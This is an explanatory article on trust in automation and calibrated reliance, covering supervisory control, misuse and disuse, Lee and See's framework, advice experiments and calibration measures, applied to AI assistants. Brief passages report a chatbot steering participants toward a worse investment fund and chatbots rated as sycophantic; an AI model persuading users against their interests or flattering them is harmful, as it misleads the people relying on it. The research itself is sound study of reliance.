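# Trust in automation and calibrated reliance: matching users' expectations to what a system can do

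## What research on trust in automation studies

Research on trust in automation studies how people come to depend on machines they only partly understand, and how well that dependence fits what the machines can do. It developed within human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, and many of its early studies took place in aviation and the armed forces. Researchers have more recently applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence, including conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

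Research on trust in automation examines cases where people trust a machine too much or too little. A driver who follows a navigation screen past a "road closed" sign trusts it too much. A household that takes the battery out of its smoke alarm because burnt toast sets it off trusts it too little, since the alarm would still have sounded in a fire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), one of the most influential reviews of the subject, describes both errors at work, where the consequences are greater. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The review defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by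 it.

### What counts as automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that does independently what a human formerly did. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan (2019) defines it by function rather than by who did the job before, and includes any hardware or software that senses, analyses, remembers, decides or acts to better achieve some result. Autopilots, spam filters and programs that draft letters meet both definitions.

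In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four types of automation by the part of the work the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Diabetes equipment can include all four. A sensor under the skin measures blood sugar, software plots the trend and predicts a dangerous low, the same software may recommend a dose of insulin, and a pump may deliver it.

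Designers can automate each type to a different degree. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a face-recognition system that collects and analyses camera images with almost no human help but leaves the decision to its operator. The degree of automation changes what the user has to trust and how late an error might be discovered. A patient with only a sensor has to trust its reading but still decides what to do about it. If a pump responds to the sensor automatically, it may deliver a dose based on a faulty reading before anyone checks it.

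### From supervisory control to misuse and disuse

Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through remotely controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Other researchers took from their work the idea of grading automation by how much the computer does without human input. The human role in such systems is called supervisory control, by analogy with an office supervisor who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

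In February 1983 nine specialists met for two days in Florida to work out how to study supervisory control. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), describes a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The operator does very little, but knowing when to act depends on watching a process that usually runs well without help.

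Sheridan and Hennessy's report has a short section on trust that already outlines much of the later research. They wrote that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not it is trustworthy. An operator who doubts a sound system will spend time checking its low-level functions, and past a certain point will prefer to do the job by hand. They expected novices to distrust a new system, but they also cited a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. In another early paper, on military command and control, Sheridan listed seven properties that bear on trust. Five belong to the machine, including statistical reliability and understandability. Sheridan later pointed out that the other two, familiarity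 and dependence, describe the user.

Bonnie Muir turned these observations into a programme in 1987. The aim was calibration, a match between a person's trust and the machine's actual competence, and Muir made four recommendations for improving it, which Ingram summarises:

- make the machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, by training users in how it works and by designing it so that they can follow its decisions;
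- tell users plainly how reliable the machine is and where its performance ends, so that they judge it by a realistic standard;
- give the human clear authority over who does which task;
- find the particular false beliefs behind a user's poor calibration and correct them in training.

All four place much more responsibility on the people who design the machine, organise the work or train the operator than on the operator alone.

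Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms that the field still uses. They distinguished use, in which an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, from misuse, disuse and abuse, the three ways that use goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever technology permits without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator to deal with the consequences. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may stem from a decision someone else made years earlier.

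Researchers have found that disuse of automation commonly follows from false alarms, partly because false alarms can far outnumber true ones when the danger is rare. Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 99 of every 100 fires and gives a false alarm on one in every 100 days without a fire. If a fire breaks out on only one day in 10,000, then over 10,000 days the household will hear about 100 false alarms and one true one. A designer who sets the sensitivity without considering how rare fires are will produce an alarm that people learn to ignore, and their annoyance is at least partly reasonable.

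Most recent authors write "overreliance" instead of "misuse" and "underreliance" instead of "disuse". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explicitly equate the terms in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The newer words avoid confusion, because "misuse" in current discussions of AI usually means using a system to do deliberate harm. A nurse who accepts a wrong dose from a computer, for example, has misused it in the older sense but intended no harm.

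Ingram reports an argument by Pak and colleagues that many early studies of trust in automation used highly trained participants, often from military organisations with firm habits of teamwork and firm attitudes to trust. The findings of these studies may still hold for the general public, but researchers need to show that they do.

### How a language-model assistant differs from an autopilot

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Its developers first train the network on a vast body of text. For each passage it receives, the network produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network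 can continue almost any text plausibly, and its values reflect much of the grammar, facts and methods in the training text.

A network trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings that people or other models give its replies, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. They then add standing instructions and a chat window, and often tools that let the model search the web, run programs or change the user's files.

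The user makes a request in ordinary words, and the language model generates a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This process doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, and a false statement can read just like the statements around it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases that a language model had made up.

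An assistant does not belong to just one of the four types. Someone who asks it to summarize an electricity bill gets analysis. The same person may then ask which tariff to choose, which is decision selection, and, if the assistant has the tools, may tell it to find the current offers and make the switch. The conversation can move from one type to the next without any change on the screen.

An autopilot does a few things, such as holding a heading or an altitude, under conditions its makers can specify. An AI assistant accepts nearly any request, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can foster an illusion of universal competence, when performance varies by domain. An assistant's output is also harder to check. A pilot can compare the autopilot's behavior with other instruments, but an assistant's answer is prose that may contain nine sound statements and one false one, or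 may give advice on a marriage or a career, where no agreed standard of correctness exists.

An engineer can state how often an alarm misses a real event and how often it sounds falsely, but no such figure exists for an AI assistant. Developers and outside testers publish many scores, but each is based on one set of questions and may not predict how well the assistant will answer a particular user's question. Companies also replace or adjust the model behind an assistant every few months, sometimes without changing the product name, so a user's knowledge of its weak spots can go out of date. Users may then trust it too much or too little. For example, a person who gave up on an assistant after last year's mistakes may now be turning down good help.

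Pilots train and take tests on the type of aircraft they fly, but most people who open an assistant have had no instruction in it. It is not obvious who would carry out Muir's recommendations, two of which rely on training.

### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence on how people use a machine's advice comes from a single experimental design, the judge-advisor system, which psychologists first developed to study advice between people. The participant, as judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

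In each trial of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from one or several AI systems, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation stressed to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

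The first answer is what makes the design informative. If a participant ends up agreeing with the machine, the agreement alone does not reveal whether the advice had any effect, since the two might have agreed anyway. With the first answer on record, a researcher can pick out the people who were wrong and switched to correct advice, and the people who were right and let bad advice talk them out of it. Where the answer is a number, the shift can be measured on a scale that researchers call the weight of advice:

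weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 kilometres apart, sees the advice "500" and settles on 430 has moved 30 of the 100 kilometres towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the person, not how good it was.

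*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered before they saw the advice. The studies were fairly large, averaging about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks that had little to do with their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The review found little work on how reliance develops over time.

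Some of these weaknesses matter less than others for research on assistants. Lay participants are a poor stand-in for radiologists, but they resemble ordinary chatbot users more than the pilots in older studies do. The procedure is a bigger problem. Participants must commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may well make them more critical of it, whereas people often turn to an assistant because they have no answer yet. The usual tasks also have one right answer, while Ibrahim and colleagues stress that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Experiments of this kind can show precisely how advice changes a judgement, but they are a less reliable guide to what happens when someone asks for a page of text and pastes it into an email.

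Research on trust in automation studies whether users' expectations should follow a system's limits, whether they can, and who must make that possible. Muir's research programme rested on three assumptions: that operators should match their expectations to a machine's limits, that they could do so with help, and that designers and trainers would provide that help. All three are in doubt for AI assistants. Checking an answer may take more time than the answer is worth, the assistants' limits are uneven and change, and the company that knows most about those limits never meets the user.

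## How trust differs from reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to a machine, and reliance is the person's use of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A pilot who trusts an autopilot may land by hand to keep in practice, and a clerk who distrusts the office software may use it all day because the employer has withdrawn the paper forms. Muir hoped to prevent errors by matching trust to the machine's competence, which can work only to the extent that people act on their trust.

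### Trust as an attitude

Trust, as Lee and See define it, applies only in situations "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Nobody needs to trust a calculator to add two and two, because the answer is not in doubt. Someone who asks an assistant for a limerick cannot predict the result but loses nothing if it is bad. Trust matters when a person asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, because they don't know the answer and a wrong one could harm them.

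Other researchers had used the word for different things. The psychologist Julian Rotter meant an expectation that one can rely on another's word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. A few authors meant the exposed position that a person ends up in after handing something over. To sort these out, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which behaviour comes at the end of a chain:

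beliefs → attitude → intention → behaviour

Suppose a pilot has seen an autopilot hold its altitude on every flight this month and so believes that it does this consistently. The pilot therefore expects it to do the same tonight and feels comfortable about it, which is trust. The pilot then decides to leave it on during the climb, and actually leaving it on is reliance. Similarly, a student who has watched an assistant solve ten algebra problems comes to expect good help with the eleventh, decides to use it for homework and copies out the solution.

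If "trust" meant the behaviour of relying on a system, a researcher who saw a pilot leave the autopilot on would have to call that trust, even if the pilot was busy with a radio call and never considered switching it off.

### What comes between trust and reliance

A person may trust a machine and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who intend to use the automation but do not have time to engage it, and others who find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Effort often determines whether people use an AI assistant. Telling the assistant who a customer is and what has gone wrong can take longer than writing the two-line reply.

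A heavy workload can have the opposite effect. An operator with six urgent jobs may leave a system they doubt running because nobody is free to take over. Raees and Papangelis also note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

How much people rely on a system depends on perceived risk as well as trust. Someone who thinks an assistant is right nine times out of ten may use it to settle a bet, but not to work out a child's dose of medicine. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, because the alternative to using the machine is often doing the task oneself. An accountant and a first-year student may think equally well of an assistant's tax advice, but the accountant will overrule it more often.

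Anyone who wants to change how people use a machine needs to know which of these factors explains their behavior. A hospital can help nurses who ignore a dosing program because they doubt its accuracy by showing them its record, but that won't make a difference if they ignore it because it takes forty seconds to open.

### What trust rests on

Lee and Moray identified three bases of trust in automation: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See matched these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues had found people look for in each other.

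| Basis | With an autopilot | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | It has held the selected altitude on the last fifty flights. | A bilingual colleague checked its last twenty translations and found them sound. |
| Process | The pilot knows that it works from the altimeter, and so knows that a faulty altimeter would mislead it. | The user can see that it looked up the airline's current baggage rules before answering. |
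| Purpose | Its makers designed it for this phase of flight. | The company that runs it offers it as a tool for this kind of work. |

People also use one basis for trust to infer another. A pilot who sees an autopilot fly smoothly through rough air may conclude that its method of control is sound, and someone who understands the method can estimate how it will perform in untested conditions. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the person observes. They also cite research on trust between people, which found that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one.

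By that standard, trust in an assistant often has a weak basis. Users can judge performance only from the answers they can check. Few of them know how a neural network produces a reply, and even its developers can trace only part of the process. Purpose does little to limit which uses to trust, because Lee and See tie it to the uses the designers intended, and the designers of a general assistant intend it for almost everything.

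Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in much the same stages that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described for couples, beginning with predictability and reaching faith only after long experience. But when Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of an automated system's purpose, the operators started with a high level of faith. The description gave them a reason to trust the machine before it had done anything. Many people probably first learn about assistants in the same way, from an advertisement or an enthusiastic colleague.

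### How trust forms

A person can take in the same information by reasoning about it, by fitting the machine into a familiar category, or by reacting to it emotionally. Lee and See call these the analytic, analogical and affective processes.

A pilot forms trust analytically by reading the autopilot's failure figures and working out the odds of trouble on a long flight. A lawyer does the same by testing an AI assistant on twenty questions with known answers before using it for research. Lee and See think that accounts of trust as calculation are better at describing what people ought to do than what they actually do, since even experts seldom consciously compare all the alternatives.

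Analogical trust takes less effort. A pilot may trust an unfamiliar autopilot because a regulator has certified it, just as people trust engineers they don't know because of the profession's training and rules. A user may trust a new assistant because it resembles a search engine that has worked well for years. Reputation works similarly. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that a rumour understating the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. This kind of trust can collapse when users find they have put the system in the wrong category.

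In the affective process, feelings shape trust. Shoshana Zuboff studied mills as they moved to computer control. One operator she spoke to used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy with a screen that offered none of these. A pilot may feel the same unease when an autopilot makes an unexpected turn. An assistant that replies patiently to someone at a bad moment may leave them more inclined to trust its next answer, though its patience is no evidence that it knows the subject.

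Lee and See consider feeling the strongest of the three, and argue that it influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. They draw partly on a gambling experiment in which healthy players showed a bodily stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain could still reason but played much worse. The experiment is good evidence that emotion helps people avoid losses, but it did not involve automation, so applying it to reliance is an inference.

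### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray examined how trust changes with experience in two studies published in 1992 and 1994. Volunteers ran a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurised orange juice. They had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without scorching it. They could run two pumps and a heater by hand or leave each one to an automatic controller, and they repeatedly rated their trust.

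Lee and Moray then introduced faults that made a pump deliver a different flow from the one set. Trust fell gradually and took several runs to recover once the pump was working properly again. Both the fault and the plant's overall performance affected trust. But trust alone did not explain when operators switched between automatic and manual control, so Lee and Moray proposed that operators also weighed their confidence in their own manual skill. The 1994 study supported this. Operators generally used an automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when their self-confidence was greater.

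A simple equation captures the delay in trust:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (evidence − old trust)

"Evidence" is the level of trust that the latest run alone would justify. The constant *k*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between trust and evidence that the operator closes after each run. Engineers call this a first-order process because the next level of trust depends only on the present level and the newest evidence. Lee and Moray's own equation had separate terms for the fault and the plant's performance.

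Suppose an operator's trust starts at 80 out of 100, their self-confidence stays at 55, and *k* is one quarter. A run with a serious fault would by itself justify a trust of 0, and a run without one would justify a trust of 80. The controller has a serious fault in each of the first two runs and then works properly.

| Run | Controller | Trust after the run | Choice for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
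| 1 | Faulty | 80 + ¼ × (0 − 80) = 60 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 60 + ¼ × (0 − 60) = 45 | Manual |
| 3 | Sound | 45 + ¼ × (80 − 45) = 53.75 | Manual |
| 4 | Sound | 53.75 + ¼ × (80 − 53.75) ≈ 60.3 | Automatic |

The operator uses the faulty controller for a second run after seeing it fail, then works manually for two runs when the controller is working properly. Another operator with the same trust but a self-confidence of 40 would never have switched to manual control, and one with a self-confidence of 85 would have used manual control from the start.

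The example assumes that the operator can see how well the controller would have done during runs 3 and 4. Otherwise, the operator gets no new evidence, and trust stays at 45 however well the controller now works. People who give up on an assistant are often in this position because they don't see the answers it would have given them. Some may also take longer to regain trust than this equation predicts.

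Lee and Moray's 1994 study also included a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier ones. The model explained between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers, which is impressive for a model of human behaviour. Trust does not account for all of this, because the model also included self-confidence, each operator's leaning towards automatic or manual control, and what the operator had just been doing. The last factor alone makes the next choice easier to predict, since people tend to carry on as they are.

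### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some would object that these operators were not trusting anything. Trust between people depends heavily on motives. We trust a friend with a secret because we believe the friend does not want to betray us, though they could. A pump controller has no wishes, so it can break down but cannot betray anyone. On this view, the operators' "trust" was only an estimate of its reliability.

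Lee and See accept that the purpose basis of trust, which includes loyalty and benevolence, is hard to extend from people to automation because automation has no intentions. But they argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions because they build it for a purpose. They add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially when it has human features such as speech.

The reply works well for an autopilot, whose makers, owners and passengers all want the aircraft to arrive safely. It works less well for an assistant, because the company behind it may want to help its users but also wants their money or attention. Engineers specify an autopilot's behaviour in detail, whereas much of an assistant's behaviour emerges from training and may not match what anyone intended. So an assistant has purposes behind it, but they are mixed, and most users know little about them.

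Knowing about a conflict of interest may not change what people do. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. In one version, participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank, which could benefit financially from their choice (University of Bayreuth, 2026), but the chatbot's influence was just as strong. This result doesn't show whether people's trust had never depended on the adviser's motives, or whether the warning reduced their trust and they followed the advice anyway.

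There is evidence that trust in a machine helps to predict what users will do, whatever philosophers make of the word, even though it lacks the mutual awareness of trust between people. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some participants could hand it to an automatic controller. Others thought they were handing it to a human colleague, but the same controller did the work. Trust was more closely related to handing over the pump when participants knew the recipient was a machine. With the supposed colleague, the decision also depended on how participants thought other people saw them, and those who believed they seemed less trustworthy were more willing to delegate. The researchers suggested that operators feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a person.

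### Preferring one adviser and following another

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, tested the link between attitude and behaviour in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) describes the procedure in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or from an AI, and most chose a person. They then took part in a judge-advisor task with real money at stake and a randomly assigned human or AI adviser. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments of this kind, in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds and 578 people over 26.

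In all three experiments, AI advice moved people's decisions about as much as human advice did. In the experiment that looked at trust in particular, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

Trust therefore predicted which adviser people wanted, but not how closely they followed the one they were given. Both deciding to consult an assistant and accepting what it says can count as reliance. The experimenters did not let participants choose whether to consult an adviser. Distrust may have most of its effect on that choice, since people who never open an assistant at home cannot be influenced by it there.

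The researchers suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with a particular piece of advice. This explanation of the attitude people reported seems right to me, and it fits with opinion polls. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew Research survey in which most American adults viewed AI negatively even though they were using it more than ever. Someone who fears for their job or resents the companies involved can still expect a chatbot to give a sensible answer about index funds, and so trust it with that question in Lee and See's sense.

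*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports a similar split in three experiments with 1,176 people and real money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, yet most chose the professional when given a choice. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. That fits Lee and See's account, in which a general disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship progresses. On this reading, trust still guides reliance, but people come to base it on the advice they see instead of the general opinion they started with.

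People can also trust a machine more than a person without any visible effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and reliance than it may appear, because neither kind of adviser changed donations, so there was no influence for greater trust to increase.

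In other research, trust and reliance do go together. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes research in which people with more trust in AI were more likely to accept its answers uncritically, including wrong ones. People with low trust in AI may still follow its advice, but high trust can be a warning sign of uncritical reliance.

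### What trust questionnaires miss

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". The answers are useful for learning what people think of a system, but they can be misleading about whether people will use it well.

Questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, but people rely on it one decision at a time. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as something researchers must examine case by case. They note that a person may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice at all. Two employees might both rate their trust in an assistant five out of seven, even though one catches its mistakes and the other forwards them to customers.

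Scores on general questionnaires about a person's tendency to trust machines are even less closely related to behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured people's potential for complacency and then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The more trusting people detected 53.4 per cent of the system's failures, against 18.7 per cent for the less trusting, although one would expect more trusting people to miss more. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say the idea needs further research.

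People may rely on automation more or less than their stated preferences suggest. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help. Musso and Kappes's participants preferred human advisers but followed the AI just as much. A company that surveyed either group before introducing a new system would have misjudged how they would use it.

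Lee and Moray learned much more from their ratings. They asked operators about their trust repeatedly while they were using the controllers, and also asked how confident they were in doing the job themselves. They then compared the answers with a record of what the operators did. A firm could do something similar with an assistant. For a sample of real tasks, it could ask staff how much they trust the answer and how well they could have managed alone, then check whether they used the answer and whether it was right.

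## What it means for trust to match competence

Researchers distinguish several ways in which trust can match competence, and a user can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a firm's staff rate their trust in an assistant's answers at 80 per cent on average, and 80 per cent of the answers are right. Their trust matches the assistant's competence overall, but they might have no idea which answers to check.

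### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot the user's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability, or competence, on the horizontal axis. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, where the two are equal. Above the diagonal, trust exceeds competence, which may lead to misuse; below it, trust falls short, which may lead to disuse. A driver who expects a navigation app to be right every time, when it is right nine times in ten, is slightly above the diagonal.

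Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes high competence from low. Suppose an office uses three translation programs that get 60, 80 and 95 per cent of sentences right. A manager who expects them to get 77, 78 and 80 per cent right has poor resolution, because the manager's trust varies little across programs that differ widely in competence.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high in a driver who trusts a car's parking sensors but not its lane-keeping, and low in one who trusts the car as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do. It is high in a driver who trusts the lane-keeping less as soon as snow covers the road markings, and low in one whose trust shifts only after a whole bad winter.

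People's trust does not usually rise and fall in proportion to a system's competence. Lee and See cite some evidence that trust drops steeply once reliability falls below a certain level, though studies have placed that level anywhere from 90 to 60 per cent, depending on the system and the setting. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. This may be sensible, because someone whose bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high can subtract two, but nobody can correct a scale that is wrong by a different amount each morning. A single figure for competence does not show whether a system's errors are predictable.

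### Putting numbers on the match

To measure how well trust matches competence, a researcher needs both on the same scale. One way is to ask users how likely each answer is to be right, then check the answers. This captures only trust in the system's performance, but it allows an exact comparison.

Expected calibration error measures how far trust is from competence. The researcher puts answers that received similar trust into one group, finds the gap between trust and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

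expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × |average trust in the group − share of the group that was right|)

The vertical bars mean that the size of the gap counts but not its direction. An error of 0 means that trust equals accuracy in every group.

AUC measures whether trust is in the right order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

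AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more trust + ½ × pairs with equal trust) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that yields the same number. An AUC of 1 means every right answer got more trust than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what a user would get by assigning trust at random.

Suppose an assistant is right on 95 per cent of coding questions and 65 per cent of tax questions. A user asks 100 of each and trusts every answer at 80 per cent. The assistant gets 160 of the 200 right, which is also 80 per cent, so the calibration error is zero. But the user trusts right and wrong answers equally, so they cannot tell when to check. The AUC, which is the chance that a random right answer got more trust than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is therefore 0.5.

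Here is how that user compares with four others who ask the same questions:

| User | Trust in coding answers | Trust in tax answers | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything equally | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Matches each subject | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Too cautious about both | 75% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Barely separates them | 81% | 79% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Has them backwards | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

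These differences affect how many mistakes users catch when they don't have time to check every answer. Suppose each user can check only 100 of the 200 answers and starts with those they trust least. The assistant made 40 mistakes, 35 of them about tax. The user who trusts everything equally chooses at random and finds about 20. The next three users check the tax answers and find 35. The user who wrongly trusts the assistant more on tax than on coding checks the coding answers and finds 5.

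The user whose trust barely separates the subjects has the same AUC as the one whose trust matches the system's competence in each, because AUC depends only on order. By Lee and See's definition, however, the first user's resolution is poor, since a 30-point difference in competence produces only a 2-point difference in trust. This doesn't matter if the user checks the least trusted answers first, but a user who checks every answer they trust below a fixed level, such as 90 per cent, will check everything.

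Even the user whose trust matches the system's accuracy in each subject has an AUC well below 1, because knowing that tax is a weak subject doesn't reveal which 35 tax answers are wrong. To do better, the user would need some clue about individual answers, such as a calculation that doesn't add up.

Grouping answers can hide a serious mismatch between trust and accuracy. If a researcher put all 200 answers into one group, the user who has the subjects backwards would appear perfectly calibrated, because the user's average trust and the assistant's average accuracy would both be 80 per cent. A survey that asks people how much they trust an assistant overall can't detect this kind of mismatch either.

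Many experiments cannot show whether people's trust matches what a system can do. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept the 96 that compared the two. They left out studies that found only that, say, an explanation raised trust, because nobody can judge whether a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. Even among the 96, they found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what the results could show.

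One test Wischnewski and colleagues accepted was whether people trusted a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass it while trusting both systems far too much or too little, like the cautious user in the table, so passing is better evidence of resolution than of calibration. The survey also accepted behaviour as a measure of trust, which risks mistaking reliance for trust.

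### The model's confidence and the user's

When engineers speak of calibration, they usually mean model calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. The formulas are the same as for trust calibration, with the model's confidence in place of the user's trust. If a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are right, it is well calibrated on those answers.

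A model's confidence can be well calibrated when users' trust is not, and vice versa. Suppose the assistant in the example assigns 95 per cent confidence to its coding answers and 65 per cent to its tax answers. Its model calibration is perfect, but if the chat window shows only the answers, a user may trust all of them at 99 per cent. Another assistant might assign 100 per cent to everything, but a user who has kept track of its mistakes might trust it at exactly the right level. Experiments have found a gap between users' confidence in answers and the model's own.

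Model calibration is useful to a user only if the confidence reaches them in a form they understand and take into account. Calibration is also measured as an average, which can hide differences between answers. If a model assigned 80 per cent confidence to every coding and tax answer, and 80 per cent of all the answers were correct, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help the user find the mistakes.

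### When one part of a system fails

The coding and tax example assumes that a user can trust an assistant for one subject and doubt it for another. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plants made a similar distinction between controllers. Lee and See report that in experiments by Lee and Moray in 1992, and by Muir and Moray in 1996, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

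Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

It is unclear which of these findings applies to an assistant. The same neural network usually produces both its help with code and its help with tax, though the two may seem like separate components. If users see them as two functions of one component, a bad tax answer will probably lower their trust in the code as well.

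Other experiments found that distrust spread even between separate aids. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges, each with its own automated aid, while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2010 study by Keller and Rice in which an aid could be 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. People trusted a reliable aid less when the other aid was unreliable. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust.

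Later experiments found the same effect with four gauges and with eight, when only one aid was faulty. The effect is therefore not limited to systems with two aids, where people were perhaps right to be wary because one unreliable aid is half the system. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms caused distrust to spread more than missed faults did.

Rice and colleagues also tested the effect with imagined failures. They asked 94 Americans to picture a flight, and told about half of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. This group trusted the masks less than those who imagined an uneventful flight did, and also had less trust in other devices on the aircraft, including the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back video. Another 120 people imagined either an ordinary trip in a rental car or one on which the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full, and the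 results were similar. How negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail predicted how far distrust spread, but the other personal characteristics the researchers tested, including age, gender and education, did not.

Distrust that spreads from one part to another may sometimes be good reasoning, though the researchers treat it as a bias. A rental company that has not fixed a fuel light may not have looked after the brakes either, and the participants had no other information about the brakes. How far distrust should spread depends on how likely the parts are to share a cause of failure. The gauge experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because participants could see how each aid performed.

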